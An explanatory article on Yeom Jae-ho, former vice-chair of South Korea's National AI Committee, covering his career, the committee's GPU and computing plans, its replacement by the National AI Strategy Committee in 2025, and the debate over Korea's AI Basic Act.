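# Yeom Jae-ho and South Korea's national AI strategy and governance

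## Who is Yeom Jae-ho, and how did a public-administration scholar come to a national AI post?

Yeom Jae-ho (염재호, born in Seoul in 1955) is a South Korean scholar of public administration and a former president of Korea University. He was also the first president of Taejae University, a private university that opened in Seoul in 2023 and teaches online in small discussion classes. He was the first vice-chair of the National AI Committee, a presidential committee on AI policy that began work on 26 September 2024. The president chaired the committee and Yeom was its only vice-chair, so he ranked second on it, which is the main reason his views on AI are of interest. He has since continued to speak and write about AI, mostly about what it means for universities.

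Some profiles still describe Yeom as the serving vice-chair, which is out of date. Taejae AI Forum's undated speaker biography, *Jaeho Yeom*, does so, as does the profile under a March 2026 interview, Financial News' *Beyond Using AI to Becoming 'AI Natives'... Start by Changing University Education* (2026), although the interviewer calls him the "inaugural" vice-chair. A presidential decree of 4 September 2025 replaced his committee with the National AI Strategy Committee, according to *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a note by the law firm Shin & Kim on the new "control tower" for AI. The new body has three vice-chairs, and the one from the private sector works full-time. Ha Jung-woo, an AI specialist who came from the internet company Naver, took that seat at the end of August 2026, according to Money Today's *Newly appointed Vice Chairman Ha Jeong-woo of the AI Strategy Committee*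 (2026).

### Career

Yeom studied public administration in Korea University's College of Law, took a doctorate in political science at Stanford, and returned to Korea University in 1990 to teach public administration. He also advised the government extensively. Shanghai Forum's *Jaeho Yeom*, a biography from his years as university president, lists him as an expert member of the Presidential Commission of Science and Technology Policy, a board member of the Korea Science and Engineering Foundation, and chair of the foreign ministry's policy advisory committee. He also led the finance ministry's team for evaluating how public institutions manage themselves. He headed the country's associations for policy studies in 2007 and contemporary Japanese studies in 2008.

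Yeom served as executive vice president of Korea University before becoming its 19th president, a post he held from March 2015 to 2019. As president, he ended scholarships for good grades and spent the money on students from poor families and on programmes such as intensive Chinese. In 2019 he became chair of the board of SK Inc., the holding company of one of the country's largest business groups. In a March 2023 interview with The Asia Business Daily, *Creating a Digital Rights Charter, an Expression of Korea's Confidence*, Yeom said that the group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, had given up the board chair to improve governance, and that the board went on to evaluate the chief executive and control salaries. By March 2026, Financial News referred to the SK post in the past tense.

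Taejae University came next. Jo Chang-geol, founder of the furniture company Hanssem, was putting 300 billion won into it, which Yeom expected to cover about ten years of operation. The opening slipped from March to September 2023 after the Ministry of Education asked for improvements.

### Scholarship before AI

A fair part of Yeom's academic work was about how governments try to steer new technology, though none of it was about AI. His dissertation, *A bureaucratic organization in a network setting* (Yeom, 1989), examined Japanese industrial policy for high technology and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which foreign observers most often credited, or blamed, for Japan's industrial rise. The title describes MITI as a bureaucracy in a network rather than a ministry that simply gives orders to industry. Later, as a visiting researcher at Hitotsubashi University in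 Japan, he studied how MITI made its policy for semiconductors and the computer industry, both of which AI now depends on.

Yeom also studied why governments act inconsistently. In 1992 he and Park Guk-heum published an article on policy inconsistency and dilemma, using the policy responses of South Korea's Sixth Republic, the constitutional order in place since 1988. Two years later he co-wrote a book on "dilemma theory" as a new way to understand organisations and policy. A dilemma here is a choice in which giving up either option would mean too great a loss. *녹색성장에 내재된 정책 딜레마 분석*, a later analysis of policy dilemmas in President Lee Myung-bak's green-growth programme, cites both works, so other scholars were still using the idea more than a decade later.

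Yeom also studied groups outside government that try to influence it. He and the Japanese political scientist Yutaka Tsujinaka led the Korean part of an international survey of civil-society organisations and interest groups, which began in Japan in 1997 and reached Korea the same year. The resulting book came out in Japanese in 2004. In its preface, *はじめに*, Tsujinaka and Yeom explained that the researchers took every organisation in the capital and at least one other region, excluding firms, government bodies and families, and posted a questionnaire either to all of them or to a random sample of 2,000 to 5,000. *日本・韓国の公共政策・政策過程に関する体系的比較研究* (Tsujinaka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2004), a project report on public policy in Japan and Korea, lists the book's chapters. Yeom's chapter covered civil society and "new governance" in Korea, particularly how civic groups became political after democratisation.

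Yeom's commissioned studies are the part of his work closest to what a science ministry needs from an adviser. Between 2008 and 2010 he wrote about a development strategy for machinery research, whether private research funds work, and how to manage public research institutes and very large research projects. Several of the clients were state research bodies. An AI programme that spends public money on chips and models raises similar management questions, though this does not show that Yeom applied any particular conclusion from these studies to AI.

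In a 2016 interview with The Worldfolio, *Korea University looks to nurture 'pioneering intellectuals'*, Yeom argued that Korean universities had trained people well while the country was catching up with the industrial leaders, but that this period was ending and students now had to be pioneers. Eight years later, at the launch of the AI council described below, he spoke of "pioneering, challenging, and innovating on an uncharted path".

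Yeom also returns to Korea's late modernisation as a warning against delay. In 2016 he said that Korea's trouble at the turn of the twentieth century had been its failure to adapt to modernisation, and dated the change of course to 1905, the year Korea University was founded. In the 2026 Financial News interview he again contrasted Japan's early modern universities with Korea's village Confucian schools, and compared today's debate over AI in universities to arguing in the late nineteenth century about whether to adopt modern education.

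Yeom's record on the role of the state is more mixed. Asked in 2016 about two government programmes for reforming universities, he called them effective but insufficient, and said the government should not be the only one driving innovation. In 2026 he predicted that governments would shrink to "only minimal roles" in setting social agendas while companies took on far more, though he may not have meant this as advice. His position does not seem to be simply free-market, because in the 2016 interview he also praised Singapore for setting aside almost 3 billion dollars for biomedical research over ten years, and said he had borrowed from Singapore and Stanford in designing Korea University's medical research centre.

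Yeom also makes a broader claim, that the present is a turning point in civilisation. He said so in a 2015 lecture, before the current wave of AI. In May 2024 he told a business forum that this was an age of volatility, uncertainty, complexity and ambiguity (Choi, 2024, *University president proposes strategies to thrive in AI-driven era*). Many speakers say such things, so this theme probably owes little to his scholarship.

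### The AI Strategy High-level Council

Yeom's first known post in digital policy came from the Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology). By March 2023 he was chairing its Digital New Order Council, a group of about 20 experts whose immediate task was a digital bill of rights. He told The Asia Business Daily that the council would look at the harms of digital technology in advance, from hacking and voice phishing to false information from ChatGPT, and that Korea could set standards for the rest of the world. He drew a comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration, saying that anyone can create a new drug, but it has to pass the agency's checks before people recognise it. The government adopted a Digital Bill of Rights later that year.

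The same ministry launched the AI Strategy High-level Council on 4 April 2024, with Yeom and the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, as co-chairs. English-language reports give the council several names, including "Supreme Threat Council", a machine-translation error. Until then the ministry had run separate groups with industry on AI chips, law, ethics and training. According to the government announcement in Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'*, generative AI had linked these issues, and officials wanted one body to address them together.

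The council had 32 members. The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Public-Private-Academic Joint 'AI Strategy Supreme Threat Council'* lists 23 private experts and seven senior officials, so the other two were presumably the co-chairs. The number of officials matches the government's list of seven participating bodies: the ministries for science, finance, industry, small business and education, plus the privacy and communications regulators. The private members included people from Samsung Electronics, SK Telecom, KT, Naver and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to invest $527 mil. to integrate AI into all sectors* (2024). Yeom had joined the holding company of SK Telecom's group as board chair in 2019. The head of Amorepacific, a cosmetics company, was also a member, since the plan was to spread AI into ordinary industries as well as to build it.

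The private experts covered general policy, AI chips, research, law, ethics and safety, and workforce training. Subcommittees were to work with the ministries to turn the discussions into plans, and an outside group of more than 100 AI companies, large and small, submitted proposals. The council could only make recommendations. Its members proposed policies, and the relevant ministries reviewed them and drew up plans for those they approved, according to Seung-woo Lee (2024) in *Korean big tech firms join Korea's AI strategy council*.

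The government announced 710.2 billion won (about 527 million dollars) for 69 AI projects in 2024, in areas such as health care, workplaces and public administration. This was the government's own spending plan, and the minister said only that he would seek the council's opinions on strategy. The press that day also reported an estimate by the ministry and the consultancy Bain & Company that Korea would gain about 310 trillion won a year by 2026 if it succeeded in bringing AI into the whole economy. Cost savings made up around 60% of that estimate.

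Yeom himself spoke only briefly at the ceremony. He hoped for cooperation across ministries, across fields, and between the public and private sectors, for results that citizens could feel, and for the determination to become "the world's best AI powerhouse". That phrase goes further than the official goal of third place, though it was a ceremonial remark and should not carry too much weight.

### AI G3 and the counting of chips

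"AI G3" is Korean policy shorthand for that goal of ranking among the world's top three AI powers. The term is modeled on the "G7" of leading economies. Most people put the United States and China in the first two places, so the contest is for third. The minister used the term at the council's launch. PACST, the presidential advisory council on science and technology, used it in a one-page plan that proposed reaching the goal through fields where Korea is already strong: AI chips, AI that runs directly on devices such as phones or cars, and digital services.

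President Yoon Suk Yeol later set 2027 as the date for reaching the goal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force*. The goal outlasted his government. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) is the action plan for 2026 to 2028 under President Lee Jae-myung, and its vision is still a leap into the top three. A rank is an awkward target for a government because it depends on what other countries do and on who compiles the ranking, so Korea could improve a great deal without moving up.

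Partly for this reason, Korean plans also use a target that officials can count, the number of GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip first made for drawing images on a screen. It does a very large number of simple calculations at once, and training an AI model mostly means repeating such calculations over huge amounts of text or other data. The largest models need many thousands of these chips working together for weeks, and then more chips to answer users' questions. A country short of GPUs can still have good researchers, but they will have to train smaller models or rent capacity abroad.

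In February 2025 the National AI Committee acknowledged in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a plan for expanding computing capacity, that Korea had far less computing power than it needed to build high-performance models. The plan put Korean models at least a year behind American ones. A few months later the new government took office with a pledge of 50,000 GPUs, which made the headline of BizHankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*. The number of GPUs is a crude measure because one new chip can do the work of several old ones, and it doesn't show who gets to use the chips or whether there is enough electricity to run them.

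### The nomination of July 2024

On 31 July 2024, less than four months after the High-level Council's launch, Yoo (2024) reported in *University president named as deputy head of South Korea AI committee* that the council would become a presidential committee by early September and that Yeom was the nominee for sole deputy head. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who had led AI projects at Google and Baidu, had accepted President Yoon's request to join the committee's global advisory group. The committee started a few weeks late. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) dates the inaugural ceremony and first meeting to 26 September, with Yoon presiding.

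Yeom was already the civilian chair of the body that the government was upgrading, and before that he had led the same ministry's work on digital rights. His background in public administration probably made him a natural choice for a job that consisted largely of getting ministries, companies and academics to agree, although that is a guess from the sequence of posts. President Lee's government later picked someone with a different background, Ha, who had run Naver Cloud's AI research centre before joining the presidential office.

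## What did the National AI Committee do with Yeom as vice-chair, and how did the role end?

Yeom took up the post on 26 September 2024 at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where AlphaGo had played the Go champion Lee Sedol eight years earlier. President Yoon gave letters of appointment to Yeom and the heads of five subcommittees. The presidential office listed 30 private members, ten ministers and two presidential officials. The two officials were the senior secretary for science and technology, who was also the committee's secretary, and a deputy director of the National Security Office. If Yeom was one of the 30 private members, the committee had 43 people including Yoon, its chair. Shin & Kim gave the total as 45, which may be the legal maximum.

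Cho Sung-bae, a computer scientist at Yonsei University, led the subcommittee on technology and innovation. Go Jin, who had run an earlier presidential committee on digital government, led the one on industry and the public sector, and Kim Sun of Seoul National University led the one on talent and infrastructure. Kang Min-goo, the head of a law firm, led the subcommittee on law and regulation. Oh Hye-yeon, a computer scientist at the science and technology university KAIST, led the one on safety and trust.

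### What the vice-chair could decide

The way the National AI Committee worked suggests that Yeom could decide very little on his own. The ministries wrote the plans. In the agenda paper for the third meeting, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, submitted a finished plan and asked the members to adopt it as it stood. The power to adopt a plan was formally stronger than the High-level Council's power to recommend, but adopting one did not release any money. The government still had to ask the National Assembly for the money, which it did two months later.

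When Yoon could no longer chair the committee, the acting president took over rather than Yeom. Yeom's role as vice-chair was part-time, and he remained president of Taejae University while he held it.

Yeom had a prominent place on the agenda of the first meeting, where he presented the committee's "vision and mission" before the science minister outlined the national AI strategy. A vice-chair may also have a lot of influence between meetings, by talking to ministers and subcommittee heads, but that work seldom leaves a public record.

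### From the launch to the third meeting

Presentations took up much of the first meeting. Yeom and the science minister spoke first. Kwak Noh-jung, chief executive of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, then described companies' investment plans and what they wanted from the government, and a vice minister explained how AI was to spread through industry. Members then discussed infrastructure, talent, safety, copyright and privacy.

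Yoon told the members that experts around the world recognised six AI powers, including South Korea, and that entering the top three was "not impossible", according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*. The president's staff made the most concrete commitments that day. They announced a national AI computing centre costing about 2 trillion won, an AI safety institute to open in November, and an AI Basic Act before the end of the year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. The committee first met that day, so it can hardly have had much to do with those decisions.

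There seems to be little public record of the second meeting. By the third, on 20 February 2025, the committee had lost its chair, President Yoon. The National Assembly had impeached him in December after he declared martial law, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was acting president.

Choi already chaired a special committee on computing infrastructure, which sat under the National AI Committee and included the heads of two state-run banks. At its meeting on 17 February, Choi announced that the government would secure 10,000 high-performance GPUs that year and build a supercomputer with about 8,000 more in the first half of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Expand AI Computing with 18,000 GPUs*. This made the main numbers public three days before Yeom's committee met to adopt them. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG's AI research institute, also spoke at the 17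 February meeting and later became science minister and a vice-chair of the successor committee.

About ten officials and 30 private experts came to the third meeting. Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President* names Yeom among them but reports nothing he said. The ministry had planned a narrower paper on computing for the first quarter of the year, but widened it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that appeared to rival the leading American ones at much lower cost. Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of Naver, opened the meeting with a talk on what DeepSeek and the Trump administration's AI policy meant for Korean industry, and asked for more public investment in infrastructure.

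Three government bodies then presented plans, which Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held* describes. The science ministry presented the computing plan. The ministry for small business proposed a public-private AI fund of about 3 trillion won by 2027, and loans and guarantees of up to 10 billion won each for 100 companies making AI for manufacturing. The privacy regulator wanted to let more developers train AI on original video and other unaltered data, which until then only self-driving projects could use.

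### The computing plan and what came of it

The science ministry planned to secure 18,000 GPUs, about 10,000 for the national AI computing centre and about 8,000 for the country's sixth national supercomputer, which would mainly serve researchers. The centre was to open in 2027, but the ministry wanted to offer computing time before then. The state-run Korea Development Bank would lend up to 2.5 trillion won at low rates to companies that joined the project, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to secure 18,000 GPUs by 1st half of 2026* (2025). The ministry also wanted Korean-made chips to supply half of the centre's capacity by 2030.

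Some of the chips were meant for a project to build a Korean large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that could compete with the best in the world. The ministry planned to choose a few "national" teams of companies and researchers and support their work. In *'국가 AI역량 강화방안' 후속조치* (2025), a joint follow-up plan of 15 April, the ministries proposed up to five teams. For up to three years, each would get GPUs, data and help hiring researchers from abroad, and annual reviews would concentrate the support on the teams that did best. Other universities and companies could also apply for computing time.

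Alongside the April plan, the government asked the National Assembly for roughly 1.8 trillion won on top of the about 181 billion won already in that year's budget for the programmes concerned. Nearly nine-tenths of the increase was for computing, including 1.46 trillion won for the 10,000 GPUs. As a stopgap, the ministries would also spend 172.3 billion won renting another 2,600 GPUs from private companies. These were not part of the 18,000.

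The money came through in May, and by July, under the new government of President Lee Jae-myung, the ministry had picked three cloud companies to buy and run the chips. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, breaks the purchase down as follows:

| Company | GPUs | For government use |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 | 6,120 |
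| Naver Cloud | 3,056 | 2,296 |
| Kakao | 2,424 | 2,040 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 |

The headline figure of 13,000 somewhat overstates the government's supply, because it includes about 2,700 chips that the companies keep for their own operations. But the government's share alone was enough to meet the target of 10,000, for the planned 1.46 trillion won. A later progress report, Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee* (2026), also describes the government as distributing 13,000 GPUs, but the shares it lists (4,000 for industry and research, 3,000 for national projects and 3,000 for Korean foundation models) add up to only 10,000.

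In March 2025 the government chose the American company HPE as preferred bidder for the supercomputer, which was to have about 8,500 GPUs and start service in the first half of 2026. Press reports on the government's AI progress in May 2026 do not mention it, so it is unclear whether it was ready on time.

The computing centre took longer than the chips. Under the April 2025 timetable, the government and private partners would set up a joint company by October, start the project in November and open the centre by 2027. At the end of May 2026, Asia Business Daily reported, Bae, by then science minister, was still promising to begin construction in the second half of the year. That August, *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* (박, 2026) described construction as getting under way. A 2027 opening would be quick for a building started so late. In the meantime, the GPUs are in the cloud companies' own data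 centres, so the delay has not kept researchers from using them.

In May 2026, Bae also gave a new target of 260,000 advanced GPUs by 2030, more than 14 times the February 2025 figure of 18,000. The two may not be directly comparable, because the 18,000 were for two public facilities, while Bae discussed the later target alongside private investment and said that companies and the government were talking about going beyond it. Even so, the Lee government clearly kept and expanded the policy of buying computing power.

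### The September 2025 decree

Lee had promised during the election campaign to strengthen the National AI Committee and lead AI policy himself. The decree of 4 September 2025 followed up on those promises. The table is based on Shin & Kim's comparison.

| | National AI Committee | National AI Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 50 |
| Vice-chairs | One | Three |
| Private-sector vice-chair | Part-time | Full-time |
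| Tasks | Main AI policies, research and investment strategy, infrastructure, regulation | The same, plus long-term national strategy, coordination between ministries, and checks on progress and results |
| Ministers | Ten at the launch | Adds defence, health, environment, employment and small business |

The decree also created a council of chief AI officers, made up of vice ministers and the deputy heads of local governments. This was probably as important as the longer list of tasks, since coordinating ministries requires a senior contact in each one. The president's senior secretary for AI chaired the council at meetings on the new action plan, according to the National AI Strategy Committee.

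The change also affected the AI Basic Act. In the version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) promulgated in January 2025, Article 7 covers the National AI Committee. In the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), dated 20 January 2026, the same article covers the committee's successor. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so Yeom's committee never operated under the law that was meant to provide its legal basis.

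### How Yeom's role ended

Yeom's role had ended by early September 2025. The government replaced the committee on 4 September, and the new one launched on 8 September. Its first full-time vice-chair was Lim Moon-young. Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Kim Yun-young Appointed to National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberative Body* (2025) names Lim in that position in November.

No official notice or news report seems to explain whether Yeom resigned, the government dismissed him or his term ran out. The simplest explanation is that the post ended with the committee. He could also have left months earlier, for example after the change of president in June. The last meeting at which a news report clearly places him was on 20 February.

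Financial News listed Yeom as vice-chair in March 2026, when Lim held the nearest equivalent post. In July 2026, the Electronic Times article *염재호 태재대 총장* (윤, 2026) introduced Yeom only as president of Taejae University.

### Was the old committee too weak?

The usual criticism of the old committee is that it mainly gave advice. Shin & Kim wrote that it had concentrated on advising, and expected the new one to be a real "control tower" that set strategy and saw it through. Money Today's *One Year Since Inauguration of National AI Strategy Committee* (2026) likewise describes the successor as more than an advisory body. Shin & Kim were explaining a new decree to business clients, and Money Today was covering the successor's anniversary event, so neither is an independent assessment of what Yeom's committee achieved. Yeom and the other former members do not seem to have answered the criticism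 publicly.

The criticism is partly fair. The old committee formally adopted plans, and the government called it a control tower too. In April 2025 the ministries assigned it to check progress on the computing plan every six months, so the idea of following up on decisions predated the decree. But it had less than five months to do this before the government replaced it, and for much of its existence the country had an impeached or acting president. It is hard to tell how much of its weakness came from its design and how much from the political crisis.

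The committee's successor, the National AI Strategy Committee, has been busier. It says its members held about 100 meetings and an overnight debate in its first three months to draft the action plan. The final version, from February 2026, has 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. That spring, 31 ministries and agencies assessed their own progress and experts in the committee's subcommittees reviewed it, Asia Business Daily reported. They found 288 of the 326 recommendations on schedule and 38 in need of more work, though it is fairly easy to be on schedule a few months into a three-year plan. There is no clear record of similar follow-up under Yeom's committee.

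The committee still works largely through the ministries. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026) summarizes its first year, and many of the achievements listed are strategies and roadmaps that its subcommittees drew up or "supported", on subjects from factories to medicine. The committee's wider powers may matter more when ministries disagree, but the summary includes no example of it settling such a dispute.

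Making the vice-chair full-time also made the committee more dependent on one person. Financial News reported in *AI Policy Chiefs Enter Election Race, Raising Fears of a Leadership Vacuum* (2026) that the governing Democratic Party recruited Lim on 6 May 2026 to stand for parliament. Ha Jung-woo, then the president's senior secretary for AI, had left a week earlier to do the same. Lim formally gave up the post on 12 May and later won a seat. 이 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다* that Bae, already one of the part-time vice-chairs, took over the full-time vice-chair's duties on top of running his ministry.

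By early August neither Lim nor Ha had a permanent successor, and 박 reported worries in industry and universities that Korea could not reach the top three by keeping things as they were. Ha, who had lost his own election, became the committee's full-time vice-chair on 30 August. He wrote on social media that day that many important issues had piled up during the four-month gap, according to Money Today's *'Second Term of the National AI Strategy Committee' Lee Jae-myung* (2026), a machine-translated article that mistakenly calls Ha by the president's name.

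## What has Yeom said about Korea's AI ambitions, regulation and safety?

Yeom often speaks about AI, mostly about how it will change society and education. He has said much less about Korea's chances against the leading AI countries. His views on AI law and the dangers of advanced AI are harder still to find, though Korean newspaper archives may hold more. The table lists his main statements since 2024. Yeom was president of Taejae University throughout, so the third column gives only his government post.

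| Date | Occasion | Government post | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Launch of the AI Strategy High-level Council | Co-chair | Cooperation and national ambition |
| May 2024 | Business forum in Seoul | Co-chair | AI as a turning point in civilisation |
| June 2024 | Newspaper column | Co-chair | Politicians and corporate leaders |
| September 2024 | First meeting of the National AI Committee | Vice-chair | The committee's "vision and mission" |
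| April 2025 | Lecture in Pohang | Vice-chair | Social change and smart cities |
| March 2026 | Newspaper interview | None | Universities, work and the role of government |
| July 2026 | Newspaper interview | None | A new graduate school |
| November 2026 | University conference in Seoul | None | Teaching |

### What Korea needs, according to Yeom

Yeom does not seem to have publicly explained why he thinks Korea can join the top three AI powers. His April 2024 remark about becoming the world's best expressed only a hope. His talk that September on the committee's vision and mission is the most likely place for an argument, but only its title seems to be public.

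He has been clearer about what holds the country back. At the May 2024 forum, Choi reported, Yeom said that people still thought in twentieth-century ways while society changed quickly. A month later, in a column called *Why politicians cannot match corporate leaders*, he wrote that AI "foretells an epochal change in civilization" and discussed it alongside the US-China conflict, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the damage to global supply chains. He saw factional politics as the obstacle at home and wanted the country to change course before it was too late.

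As vice-chair, Yeom made a similar point in a lecture to local leaders in Pohang, a steel-making city on the south-east coast. He said Korea urgently needed to design a new social system for the age of AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pohang City Seeks Smart City Solutions in the Age of AI*. Pohang was then trying to attract the national AI computing centre, and the mayor said afterwards that the lecture had helped the city think through the centre's possible effects. The newspaper reported no comment from Yeom on where the centre should go.

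In July 2026 Yeom told the Electronic Times that education should start from a person's own field, with AI coming second. He wanted people who understood a field deeply and could work out how to change it with AI. He was partly making the case for his university's new graduate school, due to open that September.

So the shortages Yeom talks about are mostly political and social. The plan his committee adopted in February 2025 was instead about computing power, models and a shortage of top researchers. Both diagnoses could be right, but the science ministry wrote the plan, so it is weak evidence of Yeom's own views. Some commentators did connect him with it personally. *The Dream of Advanced Creative Research and Development Must Never Be Abandoned*, a March 2025 column in The Asia Business Daily, described it as a plan that "the political scientist serving as the vice-chair" had reported.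 The columnist thought the plan had come late and noted that government bodies would lead and manage all of it.

Yeom has said little about how the state and companies should divide the work. His 2024 column compared politicians unfavourably with business leaders, and he later predicted a minimal role for governments. These views fit poorly with a plan in which the state buys the chips and picks the teams that build national models. He may think Korea needs a strong push from the state now and a weaker one later, but he does not seem to have said so.

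### How close Korea is to third place

The answer depends on what one counts. In February 2025 the science ministry cited a survey from March 2024 by the state agency that plans and evaluates research in information technology. The survey estimated how many years each country or region was behind the United States in AI technology, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*:

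| Country or region | Years behind the United States |
|---|---|
| China | 0.9 |
| Europe | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 1.3 |
| Japan | 1.5 |

Korea was fourth on these figures if Europe counts as one competitor. Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, accepted that Korea was behind Europe as well as the United States.

The best evidence from 2026 is more favourable. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, put Korea clearly in third place, according to Money Today's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status* (2026). Bae, the science minister, said in August that Korea was now seriously competing but he was far from satisfied. In The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed*, he described the country as "on course" for the top three, a little more modest than saying it was already there. Korea was still catching up on the large GPU clusters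 and data centres that the most advanced models need.

Koo (2026), in *A Misstep in the 'Energy Mix' Could Derail the AI Revolution*, reported one lawmaker's estimate that gave the United States 95 points, China 92 or 93, and Korea about 60. This guess deserves much less weight than tests of actual models. It is consistent with Korea being third, but the rank alone is not very informative, because a country can be third and still be far behind the first two.

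Officials in the successor committee have applied more demanding standards to the top-three goal. The Financial News' *The key task for becoming a Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Lim Moon-young, the committee's first full-time vice-chair, said in March 2026 that the goal should produce Korean companies comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, the American developers of ChatGPT and Claude. Korea has no such company yet. When Ha Jung-woo took over the post in August, he said that people were questioning how the government judged its national models, what would happen to them after selection, and whether they could compete with the best in the world. The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026) also reports that he wanted to remove delays in approving data centres.

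Ha also gave a reason for building Korean models even if they are not the best. In June 2026 the US government had applied export controls to Mythos 5, an advanced Anthropic model, and Ha took this as a sign that access to foreign AI could become a strategic matter. A country that depends entirely on imported models could lose them at short notice. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker and former software entrepreneur, argued in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* that Korea should put less effort into such "sovereign AI" and more into AI for particular uses where the country is already strong.

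Yeom's interest in people who know their own field sounds closer to Ahn's position, but Yeom was talking about students and working adults and does not appear to have taken a side on national models. In 2024 he hoped Korea would become the world's best, but even the favourable evidence from 2026 shows it well short of that.

### The AI Basic Act

There is no known statement by Yeom about the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed on 26 December 2024, while he was vice-chair. The closest is the comparison with drug approval in his 2023 interview on digital rights, but he made it well before the Act, so it is weak evidence of his position on the law.

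The Act merged 19 bills, according to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of it promotes AI, through a national master plan and support with research, data and industrial clusters, including help for small companies and start-ups. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) also listed support for AI data centres when the Act passed. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank generally wary of technology regulation, credited Korea with being the first country to put strategy, promotion and regulation in a single law. It also warned that the law's "blunt regulatory mandates" could undo the good the rest of it might do.

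The duties fall on companies that develop AI or use it in the products and services they offer. Shin & Kim divide the systems concerned into three groups:

- **High-impact AI** can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The EU's law has a similar category called "high-risk" AI. Companies must tell users about it in advance and manage its risks. In fields such as energy, health care and transport, the draft rules of September 2025 also required them to set up a risk-management organisation and guard against security failures and malfunctions.
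- **Generative AI** produces text, images or other content. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with it and mark its output, for example with a watermark. The draft rules waived this for AI that a company uses only internally, and for services that are obviously AI.
- **High-performance AI** covers advanced models above a certain scale of training, whatever their use. Their developers have to take steps to keep them safe.

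Some of these duties are fairly light. A company offering high-impact AI must make an effort to assess its effect on basic rights, but the assessment is voluntary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Fines cannot exceed 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars. The ministry also promised a guidance period before it fined anyone, and later set this at a minimum of one year. It presented the draft rules to the new National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September 2025, so the details were not yet final when Yeom's committee ended.

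### Too strict or too weak?

Industry groups objected to the Act. Five days after it passed, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper on laws that are meant to promote industry but block it. The Asia Business Daily covered the paper in *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The association's chairman, Park Sung-ho, made the argument at a National Assembly hearing in February 2025. He wanted the promotion clauses to take effect first and the duties two or three years later, because Korea would otherwise be testing such rules before almost anyone else.

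Park also thought that officials would struggle to define high-impact AI and that the labelling duty needed clearer exemptions. He objected to a clause that let officials visit a company and examine its records on the basis of a complaint alone, because a competitor could trigger an inspection with a false report. The Asia Business Daily reported that Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor who heads an association for AI law, agreed that terms such as "significant impact" were too uncertain.

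The government partly accommodated industry by delaying fines for at least a year, but the duties themselves took effect in January 2026. The fines are so small that they are probably not what worries large companies most. The complaint about vague definitions seems stronger, because a small developer may have to pay for legal advice just to find out whether a product counts as high-impact.

Critics on the other side think the law and the policy around it favour industry too much. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양승엽, 2025), an article on the Act's limits in social security, describes the Act as a mix of the European emphasis on basic rights and the American emphasis on industry, but leaning towards industry. *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, a Heinrich Böll Foundation interview from June 2026, raises the question of whether citizens and workers have any real say in policies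 that the government designs for speed and competitiveness.

A comparison with the EU supports part of this criticism. The EU bans some uses of AI and can fine companies up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Korean Act has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine would be negligible for a large technology company. Whether the Act is too weak depends on how well the ministry uses its other powers, such as orders to correct a problem, and this is hard to judge during the guidance period.

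Both camps may get further chances to change the law. Just before the law took effect, The Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for debating amendments immediately, on the grounds that legislators had written the law before they fully understood how industries would use AI. Ahn has called for annual reviews. The Assembly had already passed a first set of amendments in December 2025, some of which were due to take effect in July 2026.

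These first changes mostly concern access to AI and its use by public bodies. The Act already required the government to involve people who have difficulty using AI when it makes policy. According to Shin & Kim, draft rules from May 2026 would extend this group to jobseekers, farmers, fishers, women returning to work after a career break, and employees of small companies outside the capital region. The rules would also create a way to identify AI products that public bodies should consider first when buying.

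### Safety and international rules

In the Pohang lecture, Yeom warned against relying on technological optimism alone. He said AI was merely a tool, and that its use depended on human philosophy and imagination. A smart city, in his view, should be more than a collection of technologies and should start from how to design a life centred on people. These are the clearest cautionary remarks he has made about AI while vice-chair, and they concern how people choose to use it.

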